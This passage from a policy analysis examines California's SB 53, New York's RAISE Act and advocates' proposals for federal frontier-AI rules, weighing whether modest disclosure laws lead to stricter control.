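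SB 53 is harsher than SB 1047 in one respect. It allows civil penalties for a missing document, while SB 1047's final text reserved them for harm or an imminent threat. But SB 53's penalties are far smaller. Given SB 1047's $100 million cost floor, its maximum penalty for a first violation would have started at about $10 million.

A few provisions could help control to widen:

- By January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must send the legislature its recommendations on the law's definitions.
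- From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must send the legislature yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports.
- The legislature's findings include a warning that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".
- Courts must interpret the act liberally to carry out its purposes.

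These provisions only weakly support the text claim, because none of them lets an official add a duty or cover a new company. They do bring AI safety before the legislature every year with new evidence, which makes later bills easier to start, including bills to relax the law. The only regulations the statute authorizes under its disclosure rules would reduce duplication. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of California's incident reporting. The act also bars cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

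### The CEQA comparison

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer warned Newsom about CEQA, California's environmental review law, in a letter dated 11 August, before the September cuts. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) never named SB 53, but it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In a passage about sparing smaller companies, Lehane warned that California might inadvertently create a burden similar to CEQA's. In a post published with the letter, OpenAI (2025) said CEQA had made housing much harder to build because people in 1970 did not understand its wider effects.

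This claim is about unplanned consequences, so it doesn't depend on what Wiener or his sponsors wanted. CEQA is also a real example of a law whose scope grew. In 1970 the legislature told public agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects, which many people took to mean public works such as roads and dams. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors*, residents challenged a county's permit for a private development of condominiums and shops. The California Supreme Court held in 1972 that the act covered private projects that needed an agency's approval. It reasoned that the legislature had wanted the act to protect the environment as fully as its wording could reasonably allow. By the end of that year, the legislature had written private projects into the statute.

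From then on, nearly every large building project in the state could need an environmental study. Neighbours, unions and business rivals could challenge the study in court, and a judge who found it inadequate could set aside the permit until the agency redid the study. Much of CEQA's power comes from that delay, which can kill a project even if the builder eventually wins.

SB 53's instruction to interpret the act liberally resembles the reasoning in the *Mammoth* case, and a sympathetic court might use it to stretch a vague phrase such as "materially false or misleading". But the limits on who is covered are numbers, and no court could reasonably read $500 million as $50 million. Developers also don't need a permit that a judge could set aside. Private opponents of projects, who made CEQA so costly, have no right to sue for penalties under SB 53.

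Whistleblowers are the exception, since an employee who works on critical safety risks can sue and recover legal fees if the company retaliates against them for a protected report. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These suits could be expensive for the company, but they protect the employee's job and cannot undo a model's release.

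The CEQA comparison works better for lawsuits brought under existing law, which SB 53 leaves in place. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published by Transformer shortly before the final votes, pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. A victim of an AI-assisted attack might therefore use a company's own framework against it in an ordinary negligence case. Bommasani and colleagues expected disclosure to reduce legal exposure for careful companies, which could use their records to show good practice. In either case, the plaintiff would need a real injury, whereas a CEQA suit can start before construction begins.

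Lehane also mentioned small developers alongside the comparison, which was an odd fit for them. When the letter went out, SB 53 covered only companies with revenue above $100 million.

Trade groups made narrower complaints. Albergotti quoted an analyst for Chamber of Progress who wrote that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That is a largely accurate description of the penalty section. The group had made the opposite complaint about SB 1047, which it attacked for heavy duties backed by liability. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly called a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations.

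Their joint letter objected first that the bill focused on large companies when small ones, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, could also build dangerous models. Acting on that objection would have widened the law. The letter also warned that a special whistleblower standard for one industry would set a poor precedent, but it did not predict licences or shutdowns.

### How Wiener and Anthropic defended it

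At the hearing on 11 September, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener called it "very light touch" and then reversed the slippery-slope argument. If California did nothing and something went badly wrong, he said, there would be "a strong reaction" that could squelch innovation.

Wiener was thus claiming that a modest law lowers the chance of a harsh one. One of Ball's readers had made the same argument for SB 1047 a year earlier, but it is weaker for SB 53. After an accident, SB 1047 would have given angry legislators an existing board to strengthen. Under SB 53 they would have some reports and a published plan that had failed, and they might decide that disclosure was not enough.

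On the October podcast, Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law, said that this approach "didn't fly", and called SB 53 a transparency law. He also said that private rights to sue are very hard to get through the legislature, and that their absence makes enforcement a little harder. An opponent could take this as a sign of what he would add if he had the votes. Asked about 2026, he said he had no specific plans for more AI legislation, though he expected colleagues to bring some.

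He used the opponents' phrase himself when he said that creating CalCompute, a public computing cluster, without money to build it would "at least get our foot in the door". The remark is evidence of how he thinks about spending programmes, but not of how he thinks about licences.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, but Wiener described the law as less strict than that. When the hosts suggested that a company without a safety policy could simply admit it, he agreed, expecting that embarrassment would deter most companies. A company might be able to satisfy the requirement with a very thin document, but publishing nothing is a violation.

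Wiener also complained that people on both sides had treated SB 1047 as far larger than it was. Opponents described a more sweeping bill than the one in print, and some supporters hoped for more than its text could deliver. Supporters can therefore be as unreliable as critics about what a bill is intended to do.

SB 53's registered supporters were similarly mixed. The list has more than 50 names, including labour unions, children's groups and the University of California. It also includes the Center for AI Policy, which had written the RAAIA. This is the clearest link between the licensing draft and a law that passed, but the group was one of many supporters and is not listed as a sponsor.

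Anthropic's support mattered more. In its letter to the committee, the company praised SB 53 for using disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It would have preferred a federal law but thought AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the bill balanced safety and progress. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it already published this kind of material and the law would make its competitors do so too. Its endorsement is therefore good evidence that compliance would cost a leading developer little, but not that the company would accept anything stricter.

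### The earlier critics, and whether opposition fell

Dean Ball, who had argued that a new AI regulator would look for more to do, had less reason to object to SB 53. The bill assigns its paperwork to an emergency office and an attorney general who have many other duties, and it includes two of the three measures he had suggested starting with, whistleblower protection and transparency. By September 2025, he had left a job as a White House AI adviser. He told Transformer he was about 75% confident the bill would become law. He doubted it would ease the public's main worries about AI, but added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

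The Reason Foundation, the libertarian think tank that publishes the magazine in which Neil Chilson attacked SB 1047, viewed SB 53 more favorably. The foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* called it "already a better first step" than SB 1047 because it required disclosure without approvals before release or rigid technical rules. The foundation's main worry was that the law's computing threshold would become outdated. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every 16 months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about an eighth of that in four years and fall outside the law. The foundation therefore wanted California to keep updating its definition, a process that believers in the slippery slope would distrust.

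It also said that if the reports became routine filings from which the state learned nothing, the failure might push legislators "toward heavier tools". This reverses the usual mechanism, in which success gives a movement momentum. That possibility also gives opponents of heavier regulation a reason to want the disclosures to work.

Removing the regulator and the liability rules made the opposition much quieter but had less effect on votes. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 9 on SB 1047 and 29 to 8 on SB 53. In August 2024, OpenAI sent Wiener a formal letter opposing SB 1047 (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2025, Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position on SB 53. Transformer reported that industry complaints had moved from liability and jail to paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, and that companies mostly made them in Wiener's office instead of in public.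 Three trade associations said they would drop their opposition if the legislature amended SB 53, while Chamber of Progress remained opposed.

Other changes probably helped. Newsom's own experts had recommended disclosure, which made a second veto harder to justify, and most frontier companies had already signed the European code, which required similar safety documents. By August 2026, OpenAI had moved from neutrality to supporting SB 53 and was asking California to add to it, Fortune (2026) reported.

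The wider campaign against AI regulation did not shrink when SB 53 was narrowed. In the weeks before the last amendments, Meta set up a political fund for California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. The September cuts gave people who objected to SB 53's own provisions good reason to relax, but offered much less to opponents worried about the next bill.

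## 2025 to 2026: New York's RAISE Act and its sponsor

One candidate for the next bill was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The legislature had passed it in June 2025, three months before California's final votes on SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it. Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, and Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member from Manhattan, sponsored the bill. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked at the data company Palantir before he entered politics. He spoke more freely than Scott Wiener about what he wanted next, so his bill is a good place to look for evidence on the intention claim.

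### From the first draft to the vote

In a November 2025 Tech Brew interview, *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, Bores said he wrote a first draft of the bill in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers, who returned it with edits. He circulated another version in December and got more edits, then published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June.

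The first draft of RAISE dates from the month when the California Assembly passed SB 1047, and City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* names that bill as the inspiration. So RAISE grew out of a tougher bill that never became law, rather than following up on a modest law.

The March text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shares a good deal with SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June, which the Senate published under the same title, is shorter and milder. Hochul's later changes replaced the whole text.

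| | March 2025 | June 2025, as passed | March 2026, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing risky models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Same ban | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Duty before training | Safety plan for companies about to become large developers | None | None |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
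| Maximum penalty | 5% of training compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to write rules | None | None | The new office |

The switch from percentages to fixed penalties helped the biggest companies. The fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million equal 5% and 15% of $200 million, so the June text raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million on training and lowered it for those that had spent more. The June text also narrowed developers' responsibility for misuse by other people. Under the March text, a developer was responsible for harm that its model had made substantially easier or more likely. By June, the developer's activities had to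 be a substantial factor in the harm, and the misuse had to be reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

### What the release ban would have done

The bill's strictest clause stayed in through all of these edits. The June text barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to occur through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. "Deploying" included a company's own use of a model, except for development and testing, so the ban could have applied to systems that the public never saw.

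Developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model. They would have judged the risk themselves and recorded their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. But the attorney general could have demanded the safety plan, with no redactions except those required by federal law, and sued for a penalty or an injunction. The bill therefore stopped short of licensing, but it would have let the state ask a court to block a release before the model had hurt anyone.

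Nothing in SB 53 comes as close to release control as the June version of RAISE did. A developer that openly published a reckless framework and followed it could comply with SB 53 but would have violated that version of RAISE.

The Reason Foundation, which had treated SB 53 fairly kindly, focused on the bill's unreasonable-risk clause. Its *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" because it never defined an unreasonable risk through examples, metrics or probabilities. This is a claim about the bill's text, and the June version supports the part about definitions. SB 1047 had at least listed factors for courts to consider. But the foundation overstated the attorney general's power, since a judge would have made the final decision. It also wrongly put the threshold for critical harm at 100 million people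 and described yearly independent reviews that the legislature had already removed.

Bores thought the standard was familiar. In an opinion piece for Transformer, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he compared the bill with New York's data security law, which requires companies that hold consumer data to take reasonable security measures and report breaches, and lets the attorney general sue those that fail to do so. That law has not become a permit system for holding data. But a court can examine a breach that has already happened, whereas the release ban would have required it to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

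### What Hochul removed and what she added

New York governors can sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul signed RAISE on those terms on 19 December 2025. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), her approval memo set out her concerns and made her signature conditional on an agreement with lawmakers. Lawmakers introduced the changes on 6 January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

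The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the June text and replaced it. It dropped the release ban, the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, and the attorney general's express power to seek injunctions. The provisions that replaced them came largely from California. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the new version often copied SB 53 word for word, so developers did not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption had expected.

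This complicates the causal claim. SB 53, the modest law California had just passed, was the best available model for a weaker New York law, and Hochul's negotiators used it to replace a stricter bill. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan called the result a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules. Without SB 53, Hochul might have signed something closer to the June text, or she might have vetoed the bill and left New York with no frontier law. It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 left New York with more regulation or less.

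The amendment also created a dedicated regulator, which neither earlier version had. The new office within the Department of Financial Services will receive reports and may adopt rules to carry out the act. It may also consider additional reporting and publication requirements, and from 2028 it must send state leaders a yearly report with any "recommended updates" to the law. Large frontier developers will pay its costs. Dean Ball had warned about this kind of office in 2024. The amended law therefore offers more support for the text claim than the June text did, though it requires less of developers.

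The act leaves room for more requirements, but New York would need a new statute to introduce licensing. The extra requirements suggested in the act for the office to consider all concern information, such as sharing safety plans. Neither these nor any questions the office adds to the required disclosure statement would give officials a say over releases. A company that operated without a statement would face a fine from the office of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The attorney general could seek more for a missing document, up to $1 million for a first violation.

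### What the opponents predicted

Opponents of RAISE said little about what might come after it. The closest they came to a prediction was in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter against the bill's early text. Its signatories included trade groups such as Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, and Neil Chilson, who had read SB 1047 alongside the RAAIA a year earlier. The letter warned that the bill would make New York a de facto national regulator and set "a precedent that could significantly chill innovation nationwide". The precedent was one state's claim to regulate developers everywhere. The letter did not say that New York or anyone else would go on to require licences.

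In the same letter, the signatories wrote that the bill was "potentially requiring" affirmative approval before a company could introduce a model or significantly update one. Such a requirement would have been licensing, but no published version of the bill contained one. The March text would have required a yearly audit and did not make release depend on the result. The signatories had a better case against the release ban, but they did not single it out.

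Other opponents wrote about cost and workability. The AI Alliance (2025), speaking for open-source developers, told legislative leaders that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York, because developers cannot control how others use them. It also called the bill's computing threshold obsolete. Both objections concern RAISE itself. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, an industry campaign page, warned that red tape would crush startups. PYMNTS, a trade news site, reported that IBM and Meta complained about burdens on small developers, and that Bores replied that the bill applied only to companies spending at least $100 million on training.

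The questions Bores faced during about 90 minutes on the Assembly floor were even further from the foot-in-the-door argument. Jacob Blumencranz asked why the bill would cover a plane crash that killed 110 people but not one that killed 87. Bores answered that liability law already covered harm after the fact, and that the threshold was meant to point companies to extreme cases they should plan for. Brian Maher asked whether a company could be punished for sorting names in a spreadsheet, and Bores said it could not. Mary Beth Walsh asked whether a federal law would be better, and Bores agreed that it would. Lester Chang said he could imagine AI being used for fraud but did not see how it would cause deaths.

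Daniel Norber came closest to describing a foot-in-the-door mechanism. He worried the bill would frighten people, because New York would be admitting that it needed protection from dangers such as biological warfare. This resembles the first step of Volokh's argument that laws can change attitudes, but Norber did not predict what frightened voters would demand.

The foot-in-the-door argument rarely appeared in New York, likely in part because opponents already had enough to object to in the June bill. Opponents of a bill that only requires publication have to point to what might follow it to find something alarming, while RAISE already included a ban on some releases and penalties of up to $30 million.

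Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, is harder to classify. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In November 2025 the group announced that Bores, by then running for Congress, would be its first target. Bores told the *New York Editorial Board*, a group of journalists who interview candidates, that Leading the Future had pledged at least $10 million and wanted to show that regulating AI at all was unacceptable (New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026)). If he is right, the group opposed every AI law and had no need to argue that one leads to another.

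The group describes its aims differently. Josh Vlasto, one of its founders, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that it backs candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", which is an objection to state-by-state rules. Bores replied that the group should have supported him, because his platform also included a national framework. His reply skips over a real difference, because he thought states should in most cases be free to go further than federal law, while many in the industry want a single national standard that prevents this.

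### How Bores answered

Bores usually defended the bill by saying that companies would write their own safety plans. He told Tech Brew that some opponents rejected even regulation "as light-touch as" requiring a company to design a plan and stick to it. That fairly describes the law as Hochul amended it, but when he said it, the bill on her desk still contained the release ban, which a company could have violated while following its own plan. Wiener had made a similar slip about his own bills.

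Bores told the Assembly that an opposition memo had put the burden of compliance at one full-time employee. He was apparently referring to *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Will Rinehart had asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, so "one employee" is a reasonable summary.

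The estimate is still weak evidence. Rinehart himself took its wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be. The bill he described still had audits and whistleblower protections, so complying with the text that passed should have cost less. The estimate also counts only staff hours, so it omits the cost of delaying or losing a release, which developers feared most from the June text. It is a better guide to the amended law, which mostly requires paperwork.

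Bores's third answer was that states change their laws often. He told Tech Brew that Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774, and that the state regularly lets laws expire, renews them and rewrites them. He thought federal lobbyists feared state action because they assumed state laws were as hard to change as federal ones. This is a good reply to the worry that a bad first law will be permanent, but a weaker one to the fear of a harsher second law, since a legislature that can easily revise its laws can also easily tighten them.

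He then said that if RAISE were the only standard in five or ten years, "I would say that's a failure." He hoped that lawmakers would learn from it, improve it and eventually arrive at a federal standard.

### A foot in the door, or ordinary lawmaking?

Opponents can cite this as a very plain statement that the bill's author sees it as a beginning. Bores was consistent about this. In March 2025 he told City & State that AI might need different rules "in six years, in six months, maybe in six weeks". In May 2026, asked whether RAISE was good enough, he told the New York Editorial Board that it "doesn't go far enough". He called it the strongest AI safety law in the country and said he was embarrassed by that on the country's behalf. He listed the new office, which can suggest further changes, among the law's achievements.

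Much of this would be true of any legislator working on a fast-moving subject. Few sponsors hope that their bill will be the final law on its subject, and improving a law can mean loosening it as well as tightening it. Bores told both interviewers that states should try out policies and drop the ones that fail. The "failure" he described was also partly the lack of a federal law, and many of his opponents say they want one.

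But Bores clearly preferred a stronger bill. He told the New York Editorial Board that Hochul's edits had significantly watered down the bill, and that the version the legislature passed was itself weaker than ones he had proposed earlier. He also accepted as reasonable a survey finding that the median AI researcher put the risk of human extinction at 10%. Published safety plans seem a small response to a risk of that size, and Volokh advised suspicion of modest measures in that situation. The intention claim is therefore true of Bores if "stricter control" means stronger duties for developers. However, he did not ask for licences in either interview, and he distanced himself from people who want to "put the genie back in the bottle".

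His record also undercuts the idea of a hidden sequence. In March 2025 he was already working on a second bill that would have made AI developers strictly liable for anything that went wrong. The strict versions of his ideas came first or at the same time, and the legislature and the governor cut them back. He wanted stricter rules before RAISE passed, so its passage cannot explain why he wanted them. It might have made them easier to achieve through the office in the Department of Financial Services, but that office will not begin publishing recommendations until 2028.

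### The federal plan

In February 2026 Bores published a plan for Congress, which he later said had 43 points. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* lists proposals on children's safety, data privacy, deepfakes, data centres and jobs, including an "AI dividend" funded by taxing large AI companies. For frontier models, he proposed independent safety testing, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents, and work with allies on common standards.

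Independent testing goes further than either state law. It would amount to licensing only if a model had to pass the tests before release, as in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft. Axios's account of Bores's plan doesn't mention a permit or a power to block releases.

The proposal also looks a lot like the yearly outside audits in his March 2025 bill, a requirement he had lost before the vote. In a sense, he had got a weaker law and come back for the rest, as opponents could say. But he was asking a different legislature for something he had wanted before RAISE passed, and the plan didn't rely on New York's new office or definitions.

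### The 2026 primary

Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. Axios reported in February that Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million nationally and had recently spent $1 million on an advertisement attacking Bores over his past work at Palantir. The advertisement called him a hypocrite for now wanting guardrails on AI. Bores has said he left Palantir over its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

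Bores's campaign raised $2.2 million in 2025. By May 2026, Ben Smith, who interviewed him, had read that outside spending for Bores exceeded the spending against him, and linked it to a crypto executive and people associated with Anthropic. Bores accepted the link to Anthropic and said he also had support from employees at almost all of the AI companies. He described the outside help as an attempt to even up the contest.

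Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. The result is hard to read as a verdict on RAISE, because Lasher had sponsored it too. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists him second among the sponsors, after Bores. According to Axios, Lasher also supported a moratorium on building data centres. Voters who preferred a less restrictive approach to AI could not get one by choosing him over Bores.

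Voters also had plenty of other reasons for their choice. Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center of the AI Storm*, described a field that included a grandson of President Kennedy and George Conway, a former Republican known for criticizing President Trump. Lasher had the endorsements of Nadler, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and many local Democratic clubs. A year earlier, Bores had said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *The RAISE Act*, that AI probably would not rank near the top of his constituents' concerns. An advertisement about Palantir did not address whether a disclosure law leads to a licensing regime.

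The race may matter more for what politicians concluded from it. Bores believed that Leading the Future was trying to use Volokh's momentum mechanism in reverse, by showing members of Congress that regulating AI would end their careers. He said colleagues had told him privately that they were watching. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors and was now Encode AI's general counsel, told Axios that the attacks had backfired. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had an interest in presenting the race that way, and the attacks also brought Bores publicity and donors that few candidates could expect. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate.

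## What advocates said should come next

Alex Bores said he wanted a stronger law than the one New York got. Several organizations that promote AI bills have also openly called for stronger laws, and some have published detailed plans for what Congress should do after the state disclosure laws. These plans differ a good deal, and so do the organizations' roles in SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE, but critics have often treated the organizations as a single movement and quoted the strictest plan against the mildest bill.

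### The sponsors of the California bills

Four groups sponsored SB 1047, SB 53 or both, and in public they mostly defended the bills as useful in themselves. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Economic Security California Action described Newsom's signing of the bill as "concluding a multi-year campaign" for AI safety in the state. Its director, Teri Olle, devoted most of her statement to CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and did not ask for licences, audits or a further safety law. Groups don't normally list new demands in a victory announcement, so their absence is only weak evidence that the group had none. But "concluding" would be an odd word to choose if the group saw the law as a first step.

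Encode AI gave a clearer hint of what it might want next. In July 2025 it called SB 53 a "trust-but-verify" approach to frontier AI. Legislators added outside audits to the bill that summer and removed them in September, which left the law with little verification. Encode therefore had a public reason to want audits back, though audits would still leave the release decision with the developer. A coalition of more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, which Encode helped lead, also wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, they argued that "basic guardrails like this" would have made social media safer for children. That argument supports acting early but does not imply any particular second law.

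The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored only SB 1047, the earlier and stricter of the two bills. The Secure AI Project, which sponsored only SB 53, is part of the debate over next steps mainly because one of its founders made public a remark by Newsom.

### "A good first step"

Other groups said disclosure was not enough. In November 2025, two months after SB 53 became law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a memo arguing that Congress should not copy it. ARI called SB 53 a "good first step for transparency" but wrote that nobody checks whether companies keep their promises, and that a company could promise almost nothing. It also objected that no agency can update the rules and no official has the authority to act in an emergency. Even a company that found a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would have no duty to reduce it, ARI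 wrote, though the law does hold companies to whatever they have promised. ARI preferred the June version of RAISE, which predated Hochul's cuts and barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

The memo also quoted Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough" and "I'm just being candid." This is thin evidence for opponents, even though the governor who signed the law was calling it inadequate. ARI's source was a post on X by Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, and the memo gives no context for the remark. Nor did Newsom say, in the words quoted, what would be enough. When he vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it covered too few models and ignored how people used them, so he may have wanted wider rules for AI rather than stricter rules for frontier developers.

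ARI mainly feared that a modest federal law would shut out a stronger one, which is nearly the reverse of the worry behind the foot-in-the-door argument. California can revise its statutes every year, but Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree that it needs changing. ARI concluded that a federal law must let an agency adjust which developers the law covers and what they have to report. ARI sees these provisions as maintenance, but opponents cite them when they make the text claim because they think the provisions would let the law grow without a vote.

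ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) describes the state disclosure laws as "necessary steps toward frontier governance" and proposes binding federal standards on top of them. The plan would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would publish safety frameworks, much as they do under SB 53. After the first round of filings, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every framework, based partly on what companies had already promised and on their published research.

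The regulator would thus use companies' disclosures to set requirements. If one company demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could raise the requirements for everyone in the next round. This is an example of how one law can make the next one easier, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less at the start.

Under the plan, the regulator could raise the required level of safety but never lower it. As the science improved, companies might be able to meet that level with less demanding technical measures. Federal examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

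The plan would also let senior officials named in the statute halt the development, internal use or release of a model, or recall one from service. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit, and the judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits are much tighter than those in the RAAIA, under which an agency head could have stopped the industry for two months without the president.

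A less conspicuous clause might matter more in practice. ARI wants development or deployment to stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. Companies would have to write these stopping conditions into their own frameworks, so the 72-hour limit might not apply. ARI's plan would not require developers to apply for a permit. But *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a shorter ARI statement from the same summer, includes among its minimum conditions for any federal law that frontier models "must pass substantive, transparent evaluation". Once officials set the standard and can stop a model that falls short, the scheme is a licensing regime in most of the ways that matter to a developer.

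In its August plan, ARI wrote that publishing frameworks "is only the first step in ARI's proposal", meaning the first stage of its own federal scheme. Opponents could mistake this for a comment on the state laws, which the passage about "necessary steps" addresses.

### Anthropic's account of the sequence

Anthropic is a developer rather than an advocacy group, but it has given the clearest account of disclosure as a step toward stricter rules. It set out its early thinking in *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, a month after the SB 1047 veto. The company already had a responsible scaling policy, a set of internal rules that call for stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous abilities, and it called such policies a "prototype" for regulation. It said the law should require companies to publish these policies and should include some way to check their accuracy.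 It added that transparency alone would not be enough, because companies could declare very weak practices. It suggested that regulators might specify the standards a policy had to meet, but was unsure about the mechanism.

In July 2025, in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic called for "interim steps" while industry, governments and academics worked out agreed safety standards, which it thought could take months or years. It endorsed SB 53 two months later. Together, the paper and the endorsement made clear that Anthropic did not see disclosure as the final form of regulation.

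In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on policies that "preserve optionality, tee up a fast reaction in the future" or provide better information. He named transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that these measures were not enough but had felt like "all that was possible". He said Anthropic had supported the California and New York laws and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, and that it was now time for binding regulation. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need to pass technical tests, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

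Amodei gave two reasons for starting with disclosure. The first was that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have been mostly wasted effort. He thought a rigid list of requirements could end up putting 95% of a company's compliance work into things that hardly mattered. The second was that stronger measures were politically out of reach. Someone who favours disclosure for the first reason could be satisfied with it if the disclosures turned out to be reassuring, but someone who favours it for the second will ask for more as soon as the politics allow it.

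Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had concluded that transparency was the right approach at that time, but in an October 2024 post the company was already asking for regulation that would push developers towards effective safeguards. He recalled "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, while the post said the company had been "positive about it overall". This suggests that Anthropic wanted binding rules earlier than the essay implies, which slightly strengthens the intention claim against it.

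The essay gives opponents less support on the causal claim. Amodei attributed the change to what AI could now do, above all the cyber abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and not to anything officials had learned from company filings under SB 53. But he also wrote that AI might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need tougher controls, and he wanted to lay "the foundations to ramp up our response" before then. Opponents can cite this as a plain statement that he does not mean his current request to be the last.

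Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company released with the essay, is more cautious. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Each developer would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's own risk assessment.

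Anthropic offered several options for blocking releases. An agency could fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer had corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could limit the agency to bringing lawsuits. They could also bar it from acting on its own judgment of the risk and require a specific trigger, such as a missing report or a finding of significant danger by the developer or its evaluator. Anthropic said policymakers could start with a lighter version and revisit the choice as models improved. The document discusses licensing for evaluators but not for developers.

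As with SB 53, Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that would require its rivals to do what it already does. OpenAI's federal blueprint left the release decision with developers and, as Khan noted, would have let them release a model if the government evaluator missed its deadline. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI praised the California, New York and Illinois laws as the makings of a national standard, but warned that states that did not keep to the essentials risked "policy creep". By 2026 both companies supported SB 53, Anthropic as a base for stronger powers and OpenAI as part of a standard it did not want states to keep adding to.

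### The groups that want a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had the most drastic goal and the least interest in small steps. In its 2024 communications strategy, it set the goal of a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development and said it was concerned that the usual political process would reduce most AI legislation to ineffective compromises. It hoped to persuade policymakers of the full danger so that they would take drastic action. This is the opposite of foot-in-the-door reasoning, because it treats a compromise as a likely failure.

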